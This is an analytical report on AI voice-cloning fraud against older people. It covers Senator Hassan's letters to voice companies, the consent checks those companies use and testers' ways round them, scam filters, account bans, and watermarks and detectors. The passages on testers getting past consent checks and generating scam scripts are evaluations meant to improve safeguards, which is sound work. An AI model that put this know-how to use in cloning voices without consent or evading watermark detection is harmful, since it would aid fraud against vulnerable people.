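On July 29, 2026, the Senate Aging Committee held a hearing on AI and fraud against older people. The program for the hearing, *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), lists one witness, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, as "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam". The other witnesses included representatives of the American Bankers Association and the Consumer Federation of America.

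Del Mastro had also told her story to ABC7 News, and Arshad retells it. One morning in May, a man phoned from an unknown number and claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying, apologizing and saying she loved her mother, then cut it off. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak and to leave the house at once.

Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He then told her that her daughter would be at a grocery store. When Del Mastro could not find her there, she phoned her daughter and learned that she had been at work all along. The Martinez police are investigating, and Del Mastro does not expect to get the money back.

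Del Mastro's evidence for a clone is that she recognized her daughter's voice, and Arshad does not report that anyone has confirmed a clone was used. A mother's recognition deserves some weight, particularly since the voice spoke several sentences. But a good human impersonator could also have fooled her, because she heard only a short burst of panic and had no chance to ask a question. A criminal with a clone would also have good reason to keep the speech short and prevent questions, since playing a clip made in advance is easier than holding a live conversation.

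### The fake Biden robocall

The use of AI is much clearer in Hassan's political example. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. A New Orleans magician told NBC News that he had made the audio and that a Democratic operative had paid him to do it.

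The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and he also faced criminal charges in New Hampshire. Hassan mentions the charges but not that a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

The robocall shows that by early 2024 someone could clone a famous voice and use it on a large scale. It adds nothing to the fraud totals, because the caller was trying to influence an election and did not ask anyone for money.

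### Deloitte's forecast and Hassan's $260 billion

Hassan opens her letters with a much larger number. In May 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion a year in US fraud losses by 2027. That figure is an upper limit, and it covers fake videos and documents as well as voices.

Deloitte's $40 billion forecast is about 45 times the AI-related losses that victims reported to IC3 in 2025, and nearly twice the losses they reported from all internet crime. Hassan does not explain how Deloitte reached the figure. Reported losses from all internet crime were $12.5 billion in 2023, the last full year before the forecast, and would reach about $40 billion in 2027 if they grew by a third every year. The forecast is therefore more plausible as a projection of fraud in general, with AI driving the growth, than as a projection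 of what criminals will steal with deepfakes.

On that reading, the forecast has been too high so far, but it is not absurd. Losses reported to IC3 rose by 33% in 2024 and by 26% in 2025. Two more years of 26% growth would bring them to about $33 billion.

In November 2026, Hassan gave an even larger figure, telling the radio program Marketplace that Americans had lost $260 billion to scammers in the last year (*Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?*, 2026). She was talking about all scams and did not say where the figure came from.

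Hassan's figure is about 16 times the losses reported to the FTC in 2025, which Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) puts at $15.9 billion. The FTC and FBI collect reports separately, so adding their totals could count some losses twice.

The FTC believes that reported losses are only a small part of the total. One of its officials told the Joint Economic Committee that fraud may have cost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. That was the high end of the FTC's estimate, but others often leave this out when they repeat the figure. PBS's *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms to do more*, for example, gives an estimated $200 billion without saying that it is the high end.

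Hassan's $260 billion figure may be an update of the same estimate. Losses reported to the FTC grew by 25% in 2025 according to Fortune, or by about a third based on PYMNTS's rounded totals. If unreported losses grew at the same rate, the FTC's high-end figure would rise to between $245 billion and $260 billion.

| Figure | What it covers | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|
| Over $5 million | "Distress" scams, 2025 | Complaints to the FBI |
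| $893 million | AI-related crime, 2025 | Complaints to the FBI that mention AI |
| $6.3 billion | AI-enabled fraud, 2025 | Consumer Federation of America multiplied the FBI figure by 7.1 |
| $15.9 billion | Fraud, 2025 | Reports to the FTC |
| $17.7 billion | Cyber-enabled fraud, 2025 | Complaints to the FBI |
| Up to $40 billion | Fraud enabled by generative AI, 2027 | Deloitte's forecast |
| $68 billion | Scams against individuals, 2025 | Gallup survey |
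| Up to $195.9 billion | Fraud, 2024 | FTC estimate, including unreported losses |
| $260 billion | Scams, "the last year" | Hassan gave no source |

Gallup's estimate, which also includes unreported scams, is about a quarter of Hassan's. Gallup asked people only about the costliest scam in their household, so its total is somewhat too low, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of $192 billion. Hassan said in the same interview that AI had "supercharged" scams, but she did not estimate how much of the $260 billion was due to AI, let alone to cloned voices.

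## Do the companies check that a speaker has agreed to be cloned?

Of the four companies Hassan wrote to, only ElevenLabs says it compares the voice a user uploads with the user's own. Its documentation describes this as a step for professional clones, and testers in 2024 and 2025 found that users only had to tick a box to make its cheaper clones. Speechify still relied on users' own assurances of consent in 2026, according to a complaint by the Consumer Federation of America. The latest public evidence on VEED's consent check dates from 2024, and the latest on LOVO's dates from March 2025.

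Consent checks can only hinder fraud that uses cloned voices, because a scammer with a stock voice never has to pass one.

### What each kind of check can stop

Suppose a user finds a video of a colleague's conference talk and wants to clone the colleague's voice without asking.

The least demanding check is self-attestation, in which the user ticks a box to confirm that they have the right to clone the voice. This may stop someone who had not realized that they needed permission, and it gives the company a clear reason to close the account later if that turns out to be false. But a user who is planning a fraud will tick the box anyway, and the company does not find out whether the speaker has agreed.

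Stricter companies ask for a recording of the speaker reading a set script. Software can transcribe the recording and compare it with the script, which rules out the conference talk because the colleague said something else in it. The software can also check that the voice in the recording matches the voice in the sample. Some companies use a consent statement as the script, which is better evidence of agreement than an arbitrary text because the speaker states what they are agreeing to.

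Live recording requires the speaker to record through a microphone while the user is making the clone. If the company writes a new script for each attempt, no older recording will contain the right words. The check can still fail in principle, because the software analyzes only the sound and can estimate but not confirm that a live, willing person is speaking.

Scripts and live recording are a much greater burden on honest users than a tick box. The speaker needs a microphone, a quiet room and the ability to read the text aloud. They also have to take part, so a film studio could not clone an actor's voice from old recordings, even with the actor's written consent.

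The strictest approach is to verify identity. A company might ask for a payment card or an official document, or have staff contact the speaker before making the clone. This discourages people who want to stay anonymous and makes a ban harder to escape. It also costs money, takes time and requires users to hand over more personal data. A company that knows who the user is still has to check with the colleague to find out whether they agreed.

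### What testers found in 2024 and 2025

Hassan cites two investigations of these checks. The earlier one is Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*. In June 2024, reporters tried to clone an identifiable person's voice with eight tools and noted any technical hurdles. They found that most of the companies made little or no effort to confirm consent.

LOVO's checks were typical. Its terms required written consent from every identifiable person whose voice a user cloned, but its Genny software only asked users to tick a box confirming that they had the necessary rights. The software also had an optional form for the voice owner's contact details. ElevenLabs had a similar tick box, at least in the $5-a-month version that Proof News tested. A spokesperson said the company's professional version, which cost $99 a month, required a spoken test called a "voice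 CAPTCHA".

In the test, only VEED and Descript, an audio and video editing software company, had users read a script and checked the words by transcription. Proof News got past the check at both. VEED's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, called what the testers had done "an unrealistic use case", arguing that a criminal would have no reason to go to that trouble. He also urged other companies to add their own security. He is probably right that most scammers would choose an easier tool, but that would mean VEED's check does more to prevent misuse of VEED than to protect the people whose voices scammers want.

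Respeecher, which sells to film and game companies, was the strictest of the eight. Customers had to fill in a form explaining whose voice they wanted and why, and Respeecher required a signed agreement before it made a clone. It warned that the process could be expensive.

Consumer Reports published the second investigation on March 10, 2025. Its researchers tried to clone a staff member's voice from existing recordings with six products. They also read the privacy policies and sent the companies questions, but not all replied, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, which summarizes the study.

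| Product | Check in June 2024 (Proof News) | Check in March 2025 (Consumer Reports) |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick box in the $5 version | Tick box or similar |
| LOVO | Tick box or similar | Tick box or similar |
| Speechify | Tested, but check not described | Tick box or similar |
| VEED | Script, checked by transcription | Not tested |
| PlayHT | Tick box | Tick box or similar |
| Descript | Script, checked by transcription | Recorded consent statement |
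| Resemble AI | Not tested | Live recording |
| Respeecher | Signed agreement | Not tested |
| VoCloner | None beyond a "noncommercial use" rule | Not tested |

The researchers used only one person's voice, but that was enough for their main finding. If a product makes a clone after the user ticks a box, one successful attempt shows that it has no technical barrier. The study is weaker evidence of how well the barriers at Descript and Resemble AI would stop criminals, because a few attempts cannot establish a failure rate.

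News reports differ on Resemble AI and Descript. Consumer Reports counted four products that failed to take basic steps, while NBC Miami reported that five had safeguards that were easy to bypass. The fifth was Resemble AI, whose live-recording rule the researchers had got around. NBC Miami called Descript's consent statement "somewhat effective", but IT Brew (2025) reported that Consumer Reports thought users could easily get past it.

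The companies asked for little information about their customers. Speechify, LOVO, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address, Thomas Claburn reported in The Register. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1, so these two would normally have had payment details as well. Descript had one of the two technical consent checks in the study, which shows that a company can check for a speaker's consent and still know little about who its users are.

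Consumer Reports recommended that companies get a unique recorded consent statement from each speaker, collect credit card details and adopt "know your customer" practices, the identity checks that banks use. It also suggested that they consider having staff oversee each clone instead of letting users do everything themselves. Other recommendations listed by Gradient Flow include watermarks, filters for harmful content and collecting as little data as possible. Collecting little data is somewhat at odds with identity checks, which require a company to hold more information about its customers.

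### What the four companies require now

**ElevenLabs** says in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), a blog post last updated on October 5, that Voice CAPTCHA compares an uploaded sample with a real-time recording of the user reading a newly generated script. As described, this is stricter than any automated check in the two investigations because it combines a script, a voice match and live recording.

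The post does not specify which clones need the check. ElevenLabs' *Verify PVC verification captcha*, a page for software developers that was online in May 2026, presents it as part of making a professional voice clone. The company also sells Instant Voice Cloning, which works from much shorter recordings. According to ElevenLabs' February 2026 help page *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?*, users can share professional clones in the public library only after a person has verified them, and cannot share instant clones there at all. This rule covers only sharing in the library, and a scammer can use a clone without sharing it there.

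ElevenLabs listed Voice CAPTCHA among its existing safeguards in its reply to Consumer Reports, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, yet the researchers only had to tick a box. These accounts can both be true if the check applied only to professional clones. Instant clones are also good enough to deceive people, as listening experiments by Barrington and colleagues showed. It therefore matters when ElevenLabs requires live audio, which Hassan asks in request 3.

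Honest users can fail the check. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, which was online in June 2026, tells users who have run out of attempts to wait 24 hours or contact support. It advises them to avoid background noise, speak in a style similar to their sample and read each line only once. It does not give the number of people who fail.

The most recent evidence on **Speechify** is Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated July 27, which the advocacy group prepared with UCLA law students for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. It appears to be the only published retest of any of the four companies since March 2025. Its claims are allegations by a group that wants regulators to act against Speechify, but it includes screenshots, and its main result matches what Consumer Reports found 16 months earlier.

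According to the complaint, Speechify asked users to tick a box and enter a name, but did not verify the name or the speaker's consent. Opening an account took only an email address. Speechify also displayed a script for the speaker to read, but did not check that the recording matched it. The Consumer Federation of America calls this a false safeguard, because people would assume that the script is there to confirm consent. Speechify may have used the script only to collect a clear sample with a good range of sounds.

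The group also argues that criminals could use Speechify without leaving a trail to a real person. This may be overstated for paying customers, because a card payment usually leaves more of a trail than an email address does. Speechify's cloning was free in March 2025, but by July 2026 the company sold it in plans that started at $19 a month, billed annually at $228. The Consumer Federation of America replies that Speechify's paywall is easy to avoid.

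Speechify's terms prohibit deceptive or misleading clones of people who have not explicitly agreed. But in April 2026, its voice-cloning page still said that users could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and suggested sampling a loved one's voice, without mentioning that person's permission.

**VEED.** The latest public account of VEED's consent process is Proof News's June 2024 description of its script check. VEED was still advertising voice cloning in February 2026, when Hassan's staff consulted its website, but the check may have changed since 2024. VEED's answer to Hassan's letter, if it gives one, could show how the process works now.

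The latest public evidence on **LOVO** is also the tick box reported in the March 2025 study. LOVO filed for liquidation in May 2026, so whether it would have improved its check now matters little in practice.

### Voices of public figures

Companies can refuse to clone particular people, whatever the user says about consent. In *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards*, Huo (2024) reported for NPR on a study in which some of the most popular tools cloned political leaders' voices despite rules against it. When the report came out in May 2024, ElevenLabs was already using a no-go list of people whose voices it would not clone, but in June the list still covered only candidates in US presidential elections and British general elections.

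By March 2025 the list had grown to hundreds of public figures. In its October 2026 post, ElevenLabs says it screens each uploaded sample against the list and adds names in response to news events, user reports and its own monitoring. The company says the system is "designed to block" these voices, but does not give a success rate or the number of clones it has stopped.

ElevenLabs does not explain how the screening works either. A typical system would compare each sample with stored descriptions of the protected voices and block it when the similarity score is high enough. If the company sets a low threshold, it catches more impersonations, but it also blocks more people who happen to sound like someone famous. Suppose the list has 500 voices and the software wrongly matches two unrelated people once in every 100,000 comparisons. The chance that an honest user is blocked by mistake is then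 about:

500 × 1/100,000 = 0.5%, or 1 user in 200

With 5,000 voices on the list, it would be nearly 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company cannot simply add everyone to the list, and why a success rate is hard to judge without the false alarm rate.

A no-go list is most useful against scams that exploit a celebrity's credibility, such as fake investment offers. It doesn't stop a scammer from cloning a college student's voice to call the student's grandparents, because the student isn't famous enough to be on the list.

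VEED told Proof News in 2024 that it had recently begun automatically blocking the voices of well-known politicians and celebrities. Consumer Reports did not include VEED in its later study, so the company has not had to show publicly how well the blocking works.

Speechify has licensed some celebrity voices, including Snoop Dogg's, and a contract with the speaker is stronger evidence of consent than any automated check. For other public figures, it relied on users to confirm that they were not uploading a celebrity's or politician's voice, according to the Consumer Federation of America. The group's testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall. They also objected to a stock voice that Speechify called "Mr. President" in its app and promoted on its blog as a Barack Obama voice simulator. The group found no evidence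 that Obama had licensed it, but he may have, because such contracts are often private.

### Children's voices

ElevenLabs' ban on cloning minors' voices is hard to enforce with the checks described so far, because a voice match can confirm that the same person made two recordings but not that person's age. A 16-year-old may sound like an adult, and some adults sound young. The company's October 2026 post does not mention an age check.

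The other three companies' rules are less clear. In 2024, Proof News examined eight tools, including those from all three companies, and found that most did little or nothing to ensure that a cloned voice belonged to a consenting adult.

Consent checks do not apply to a child's voice that software invented, because no real child was cloned. In the letters that the Joint Economic Committee published, Hassan points to a "School Boy" voice generator on ElevenLabs' website and to a design tool that can produce "adolescent" voices. These voices have ordinary uses in cartoons and audiobooks, but a criminal could also use one to play a frightened grandchild or to pose as a child online. A company can reduce that risk only by monitoring and controlling what users do with the voice.

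### The case for lighter checks

Even critics of voice cloning accept that it has uses. Consumer Reports says it can make audio editing and narration easier, and McAfee's chief technology officer, Steve Grobman, told Axios (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025) that it can give a voice to people who cannot speak and help others communicate across languages. The companies can reasonably argue that each extra consent check will keep some honest people from using it.

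The strength of that argument depends on the use. ElevenLabs writes that voice AI can make election information accessible to people who have poor eyesight, read with difficulty or speak another language. But a service that reads leaflets aloud can use a stock voice, so stricter checks on cloning would not affect it. Someone who wants their own voice to narrate a podcast or speak a translation can usually read a script without much trouble.

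A live check is hardest to apply to people who have already lost their speech. They may have hours of old recordings and every right to use them, but they cannot read a new script aloud, so a strict check would exclude one of the groups that cloning helps most. ElevenLabs runs a program that aims to provide a million voices to people with permanent speech loss from conditions such as ALS and cerebral palsy. Patients and clinicians can apply through its website, according to Plushcap, which summarizes technology companies' blog posts. An application process lets staff review these cases individually, so a company could keep the live check for everyone else. A ban on cloning minors would need a similar exception, because children can lose their speech too.

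A check that assumes the user and the speaker are the same person also disadvantages people who have permission to clone someone else's voice. The Consumer Federation of America proposes that the voice's owner confirm consent from their own account, or by live audio or video. This would let a producer clone the voice of an actor in another city, but it would add a delay, and it would work only if the company could tell that the second account belonged to the actor.

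Ease of use is a weaker defense. The Consumer Federation of America argues that the risks of anonymous cloning far outweigh the "marginal convenience" of a quick sign-up, and that identity checks are affordable. Ben Winters, who directs its work on AI, said in a statement (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) that companies cannot release powerful tools "without meaningful safeguards" and then disclaim responsibility for fraud. Neither side has published figures on how much these checks inconvenience honest users, such as the share who fail a voice match or give up when they see one.

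Some companies have decided that even a strict check is not enough. Claburn reported that by March 2025, Microsoft had declined to release its VALL-E 2 voice model to the public because of the risk of impersonation, and OpenAI had limited access to its Voice Engine. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, asks for much less. In a summary of the study quoted by Biometric Update, she said companies can use techniques that make it "a bit harder" to clone someone without consent. A recorded consent statement would be a modest change for a company that now uses only a tick box, and Descript already includes one in a product for ordinary consumers.

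## Can the companies spot scammers among their users?

The companies can spot some scammers. A company that hosts a voice tool can read everything a user asks it to say, but it usually cannot tell whom the user calls or what that person replies. ElevenLabs says it screens for fraud and bans offenders. Testers reported in July 2026 that Speechify read out well-known scam scripts without any warning. None of the four companies Hassan wrote to appears to have published how many users it has banned for scams.

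### What a voice company can see

When a criminal generates and downloads an audio file, the company receives the text, the choice of voice and any sample uploaded for cloning. It can also record the account's email address, payment details, device and internet address, and how much audio the account makes.

After a criminal downloads the cloned audio, the company does not learn which number they dial, what the victim says or whether the victim sends money.

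The text a user submits is often ambiguous. A courier, a scammer and a bank that trains its staff to recognize fraud might all request the same message about an unpaid delivery fee. Some clips contain no suspicious words. In Deborah Del Mastro's case, the demands came from a man, not from the voice she took for her daughter's. If that voice was a clone, the company behind the tool may never have received any text that mentioned money.

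The evidence a company has depends on the product. In voice conversion, the user supplies speech, so the company has to transcribe it before checking the words, and it has almost no time to do so during a live call. A hosted voice agent has to process the other person's replies to answer them, so the company may have a record of the whole conversation. Speechify sells such agents under the name SIMBA. According to its *Privacy Policy* for the product, employees do not normally access call transcripts or recordings, but may do so to investigate a confirmed violation, among other reasons. Staff would therefore usually need other evidence of a scam before they could listen to the call.

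### Phrase lists and classifiers

The simplest way to look for scams is to compare each text with a list of terms such as "gift card" or "bail money" and block or flag any match. This check is fast and inexpensive, but scammers can choose other words, and many honest advertisements mention gift cards. So it matters how often a company tests and updates its list, which Hassan asks about.

A classifier is a model trained on examples of scams and ordinary text. It scores a whole passage on how likely it is to be fraudulent, and the company decides how high the score must be before it acts. A classifier can detect a combination, such as a relative in custody, an urgent payment and a plea for secrecy, even if none of the words is on a list. It cannot determine whether a suspicious script is for a scam or a radio play.

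ElevenLabs says its automated systems look for scams, fraud, hate speech and child sexual exploitation. They can block some content before the audio is generated, and may classify other content afterwards to help human reviewers. The company does not publish how many scams these systems catch or how many legitimate requests they block by mistake.

The Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify for its July 2026 complaint by entering scripts based on known scams. In one, a courier was holding a package over a $1.45 shipping fee. In others, a boss wanted five $100 gift cards, a tax official threatened criminal charges, and a grandchild needed $5,000 for bail. Speechify read the scripts aloud in both stock and cloned voices, and the testers saw no flag, warning or restriction.

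The group argues that Speechify may have no content moderation, citing company policies under which employees do not monitor what users create and nobody reviews it systematically. The test is good evidence that Speechify did not block even obvious scams in advance, but weaker evidence about what happened later, because the company could have flagged the accounts internally without telling the testers.

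Strict filters would also cause problems for some users with disabilities. People use Speechify's app to listen to their email, and some of that email comes from scammers. If the app refused to read a suspicious message, a user with poor eyesight might not find out what it said. Speechify could avoid this by filtering only the audio that users export. The problem is harder to solve for someone who has lost their speech and talks through a clone of their voice, because a filter could cut them off when they ask a relative for money. The company would also be monitoring their private conversations.

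### Why most alarms would be false

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users make one million requests, of which 100 are fraudulent. A filter catches 90% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Fraudulent requests flagged: 100 × 90% = 90
- Honest requests flagged: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999
- Share of flagged requests that are fraudulent: 90 / 10,089 = 0.9%

The filter wrongly flags only one honest request in 100, but more than 99% of its alarms are false because honest requests outnumber fraudulent ones by almost 10,000 to one.

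If the company blocked every flagged request automatically, it would turn away 111 honest requests for each fraudulent one it stopped. Ten fraudulent requests would still get through, and the scammers it stopped could try again with a different text.

Human review would spare most of the honest users, but at one minute per request, reviewing the 10,089 flagged requests would take 168 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. ElevenLabs co-founder Mati Staniszewski said in an interview published by Fortune (2024) that five of the company's 40 employees handled content moderation in January 2024. The company is much larger now, but does not seem to have published a newer figure for moderators.

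The company could also make the filter less sensitive. Suppose it then caught 50 of the 100 fraudulent requests, let the other 50 through, and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the honest ones. Reviewers would have about 150 requests to check, a third of them fraudulent, and could finish in two and a half hours.

Judging whole accounts works better than judging single requests. Suppose the 100 fraudulent requests came from five accounts that made 20 each. The original filter would flag about 18 requests from each of these accounts, but only 0.2 on average from an honest account that made 20. Reviewers could start with the accounts that have the most flags. In practice the difference would be smaller, because a crime podcast or a course on avoiding fraud might set off the filter repeatedly. A scammer who needs only one clip would not collect enough flags to stand out.

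Staniszewski also said in the interview that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive. Even if he was right, the amount of misuse could still have been large. ElevenLabs had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months, and 1% of that would be more than a year of continuous speech. In the invented example, the honest share is higher, at 99.99% of requests.

### Scams that use stock voices

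A scammer who uses a stock voice to pose as a romantic interest, a bank clerk or a tax official isn't copying a real person's voice, so neither a consent check nor a list of protected public figures applies. The company can catch this scammer only by monitoring what the account does.

Scammers who pose as officials are easier to detect because their scripts usually name an organization. A company could flag any text in which the speaker claims to be calling from the tax authorities, then check whether the account belongs to those authorities. The check works only if the company knows who its customers are.

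Romance scams are harder to spot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides scams into three stages: making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. A flirtatious voice message belongs to the second stage, and its text may match what a real partner or a video game character would say. The request for money may come weeks later in a written message that the voice company never sees.

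One of OpenAI's cases shows how a criminal group can split up this work. A network very likely based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service, "Klub Romantis", to Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where staff pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The network used written messages, but if it had paid a voice company to generate the receptionist's greeting, that company would have received only a few flirtatious lines, with no mention of payments.

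Removing the flirtatious voices that Hassan mentions would probably achieve little, because a scammer can have a neutral voice read an affectionate text or design a new voice. A new account that generates the same declaration of love dozens of times, each with a different first name, might be a more useful warning sign. But the account could belong to a business selling personalized Valentine's messages, so a person should review it before anyone bans it.

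### Bans, returning users and the police

Fortune reported in January 2024 that ElevenLabs had banned the account behind the fake Biden audio. The ban came within days of the robocall, too late to stop the calls. Hassan does not mention ElevenLabs' connection to the robocall in her Joint Economic Committee letters.

A ban is useful only if the company recognizes the same person when they come back. Software can compare a new account's device, internet address and email domain with those of earlier accounts. The payment company Stripe, which sells such software, says that over two months it enabled ElevenLabs to block 2,000 users a day from abusing its free tier. This is the largest enforcement figure available for any of the four companies, but it counts people who open extra accounts to avoid paying, and does not show how many of them, if any, were scammers.

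Payment details also make a banned user easier to recognize, unless they pay with someone else's card. A company that asks only for an email address has much less information to compare. ElevenLabs says in an undated post that only users who have verified their account with bank details can clone voices.

ElevenLabs does not publish its criteria for referring users to the police or how many referrals it has made. A referral can achieve more than a ban because investigators can obtain the phone and bank records that connect an account to a victim. But a company that passed on every automated alarm would send the police too many false ones, so its staff need to review each case first.

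Some of the best leads come from outside the company. ElevenLabs takes reports of abuse from the public and gets information about possible misuse from other organizations. OpenAI began one of its 2026 investigations after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The scammers were using messaging services to contact their targets, so WhatsApp could see things that OpenAI could not. Phone companies and banks could provide similar help to voice companies.

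### What large AI developers publish

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The increase could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection, and the totals alone do not show which.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher, because an honest user may switch to another service instead of appealing.

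Anthropic's total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where it does not offer its products, and the company gives no separate figure for fraud. It does separately publish the number of reports it sends to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse cases, so it can break down at least some of its enforcement by type.

OpenAI publishes case studies several times a year, though not all concern fraud. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, covers a political influence operation. In the case that began with WhatsApp's tip, OpenAI banned a Cambodian network, shared information with the authorities and took steps to keep the scammers from returning. OpenAI does not say how many accounts were involved.

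These cases are detailed because the criminals used ChatGPT for office work. The "Klub Romantis" network used it to translate messages between supervisors and staff and to write reports on how much to take from each victim. Some users identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A voice company would rarely receive such material, because its users mostly send it words to be spoken. Even with this evidence, OpenAI could not verify how many victims there were or how much they had lost.

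| Company | What it has published about enforcement | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Describes filters, human review, bans and police referrals | No public total |
| LOVO | Rule against unlawful use | No public total |
| Speechify | Rule against fraud; policies disclaim systematic review | No public total |
| VEED | Rule against fraud | No public total |
| Anthropic | Half-yearly totals for bans and appeals | 11.4 million, all violations, January–June 2026 |
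| OpenAI | Case studies of scam networks | No total in its scam case studies |

Hassan had already asked some large developers for more precise figures. In December 2025 she and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to companies including Anthropic and Google (Joint Economic Committee, 2025). They requested yearly counts of scams detected by software, scams reported by users, cases sent to human review and accounts suspended. They also asked how each company tells an honest mass mailing from a fraudulent one.

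Her April letters to the voice companies contain no similar question about honest users. A company could therefore block all 10,089 flagged requests in the invented example and report the total as a success, although only 90 were fraudulent.

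## Can a fake voice be traced to the tool that made it?

A fake voice can sometimes be traced if someone kept a recording and the tool hid a watermark in the audio. ElevenLabs began doing this in June 2026. Anyone with a free account can check a file for the watermark, but the check recognizes only ElevenLabs audio. The best audio detectors don't need a watermark and can now recognize almost every fake in a clean file. They make more mistakes on phone calls, and they usually estimate only whether a voice is fake, not which tool made it.

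Hassan asks about detection tools in request 7 and about watermarks in request 8. The answers matter to victims, who need a warning during the call, and to the police, who need evidence afterwards.

### What each method can prove

Suppose a criminal generates a voicemail in a cloned voice and the victim's family saves it.

If the tool added a **watermark**, software that knows its pattern can look for it in the recording. A match is strong evidence that the company's tool made the audio, as long as the software rarely reports a watermark that isn't there and nobody can copy the watermark onto other audio. A missing watermark proves very little, because the voice may be real, the tool may not add watermarks, or the phone line may have damaged the watermark.

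A tool can also attach **signed information** to the file about where the audio came from and any later edits. The main standard is C2PA. The company's software calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the information and whether the file has changed since. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that the information stays linked to the file only while the file's bytes stay the same. Converting the file to another format or uploading it to a website can break that link or remove the information.

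When the criminal plays the clip into a call, the phone turns the sound into a new compressed stream, and the file and its signed record stay on the criminal's computer. If the victim's voicemail service saves the message, it creates a new file without the record.

An **audio detector** estimates from the sound alone whether a recording is AI-generated, so it works without help from the company that made the voice. Its developers train it on real and fake speech.

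| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | Does it survive a phone call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A particular company's tool probably made the audio | Very little | Sometimes |
| Signed information | The company signed this exact file | Very little | No |
| Audio detector | The voice is probably AI-generated | The voice may be real, or the detector missed a fake | Yes, but with more errors |

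### How software hides and reads a watermark

AudioSeal, a freely available watermark for speech, shows how the method works.

1. A neural network takes the speech and a short message and produces a faint extra signal. Its developers trained it to put this signal where louder sounds hide it from the ear.
2. The software adds the two together: marked audio = original audio + watermark.
3. Another network later examines the recording in short slices and estimates whether each one has the mark. If enough of them do, the software reports a watermark and reads the message.

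In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the original audio had about 540 times the power of AudioSeal's watermark. The watermark carried a 16-bit message, which has 65,536 possible values. That is enough to identify a company, but not to give each of several million clips its own number.

Whether the mark survives a phone call depends partly on its frequency. A traditional phone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz. AudioSeal's main version puts most of its mark below 2,000 hertz. After Kazempourradi and colleagues converted marked audio to the telephone rate and back, software still read 99.9% of the bits correctly. A second version, for live streaming, puts most of its mark between 4,000 and 6,000 hertz, and the software read only 50.5% of the bits correctly, about what guessing would give. Many 4G and 5G calls carry higher frequencies,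 so whether this mark survives might depend on the type of call.

### SynthID at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs uses SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind introduced for AI images in August 2023, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Sood (2026) reported on June 26 that ElevenLabs had adopted it, in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*. In the ElevenLabs announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher says the mark survives compression, trimming and changes of speed, and that nobody can copy it onto other audio. Fletcher reports a high detection rate and few false positives but gives no figures, and does not mention phone calls.

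ElevenLabs first watermarked speech that free users generated from text, along with the output of "select paid features." It planned to cover all subscription tiers and audio products during July, according to the company's *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. In a post last updated in October, ElevenLabs wrote that it had recently begun adding SynthID to its content but did not confirm that it had finished. Cloning required a $5 payment when Consumer Reports tested it in 2025. If that was still true in June 2026, the first phase may have missed most clones, unless cloning was one of the select paid features.

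ElevenLabs did not watermark any audio before June 2026, and it still generally does not watermark audio from other companies' models that it offers on its platform, according to its documentation page *Audio detector*.

To check a clip, a user signs in and uploads it to ElevenLabs' Audio Detector. The detector cannot read SynthID marks from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI, and Google's SynthID checkers, including the one in Gemini, cannot yet read the marks in ElevenLabs audio, according to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated by ElevenLabs*. OpenAI has a separate checker for audio from its own products. A family with a suspicious voicemail would therefore have to try one company's website after another, and negative results from all of them would not show that the voice was real.

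ElevenLabs has also offered a different tool, the AI Speech Classifier, since 2023. It is trained to recognize the sound of ElevenLabs' own products rather than to find a hidden mark. ElevenLabs reports that in its test on unmodified files, 99% of the flagged clips came from its products, but the classifier missed a fifth of the ElevenLabs clips.

The 99% figure depends on the mix of clips in the test. If half of them came from ElevenLabs, which the company does not specify, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the others. Now suppose people submit 10,000 clips, of which only 100 come from ElevenLabs:

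- ElevenLabs clips flagged: 100 × 80% = 80
- Other clips flagged: 9,900 × 0.8% = about 80

Half of the positive results would then be wrong.

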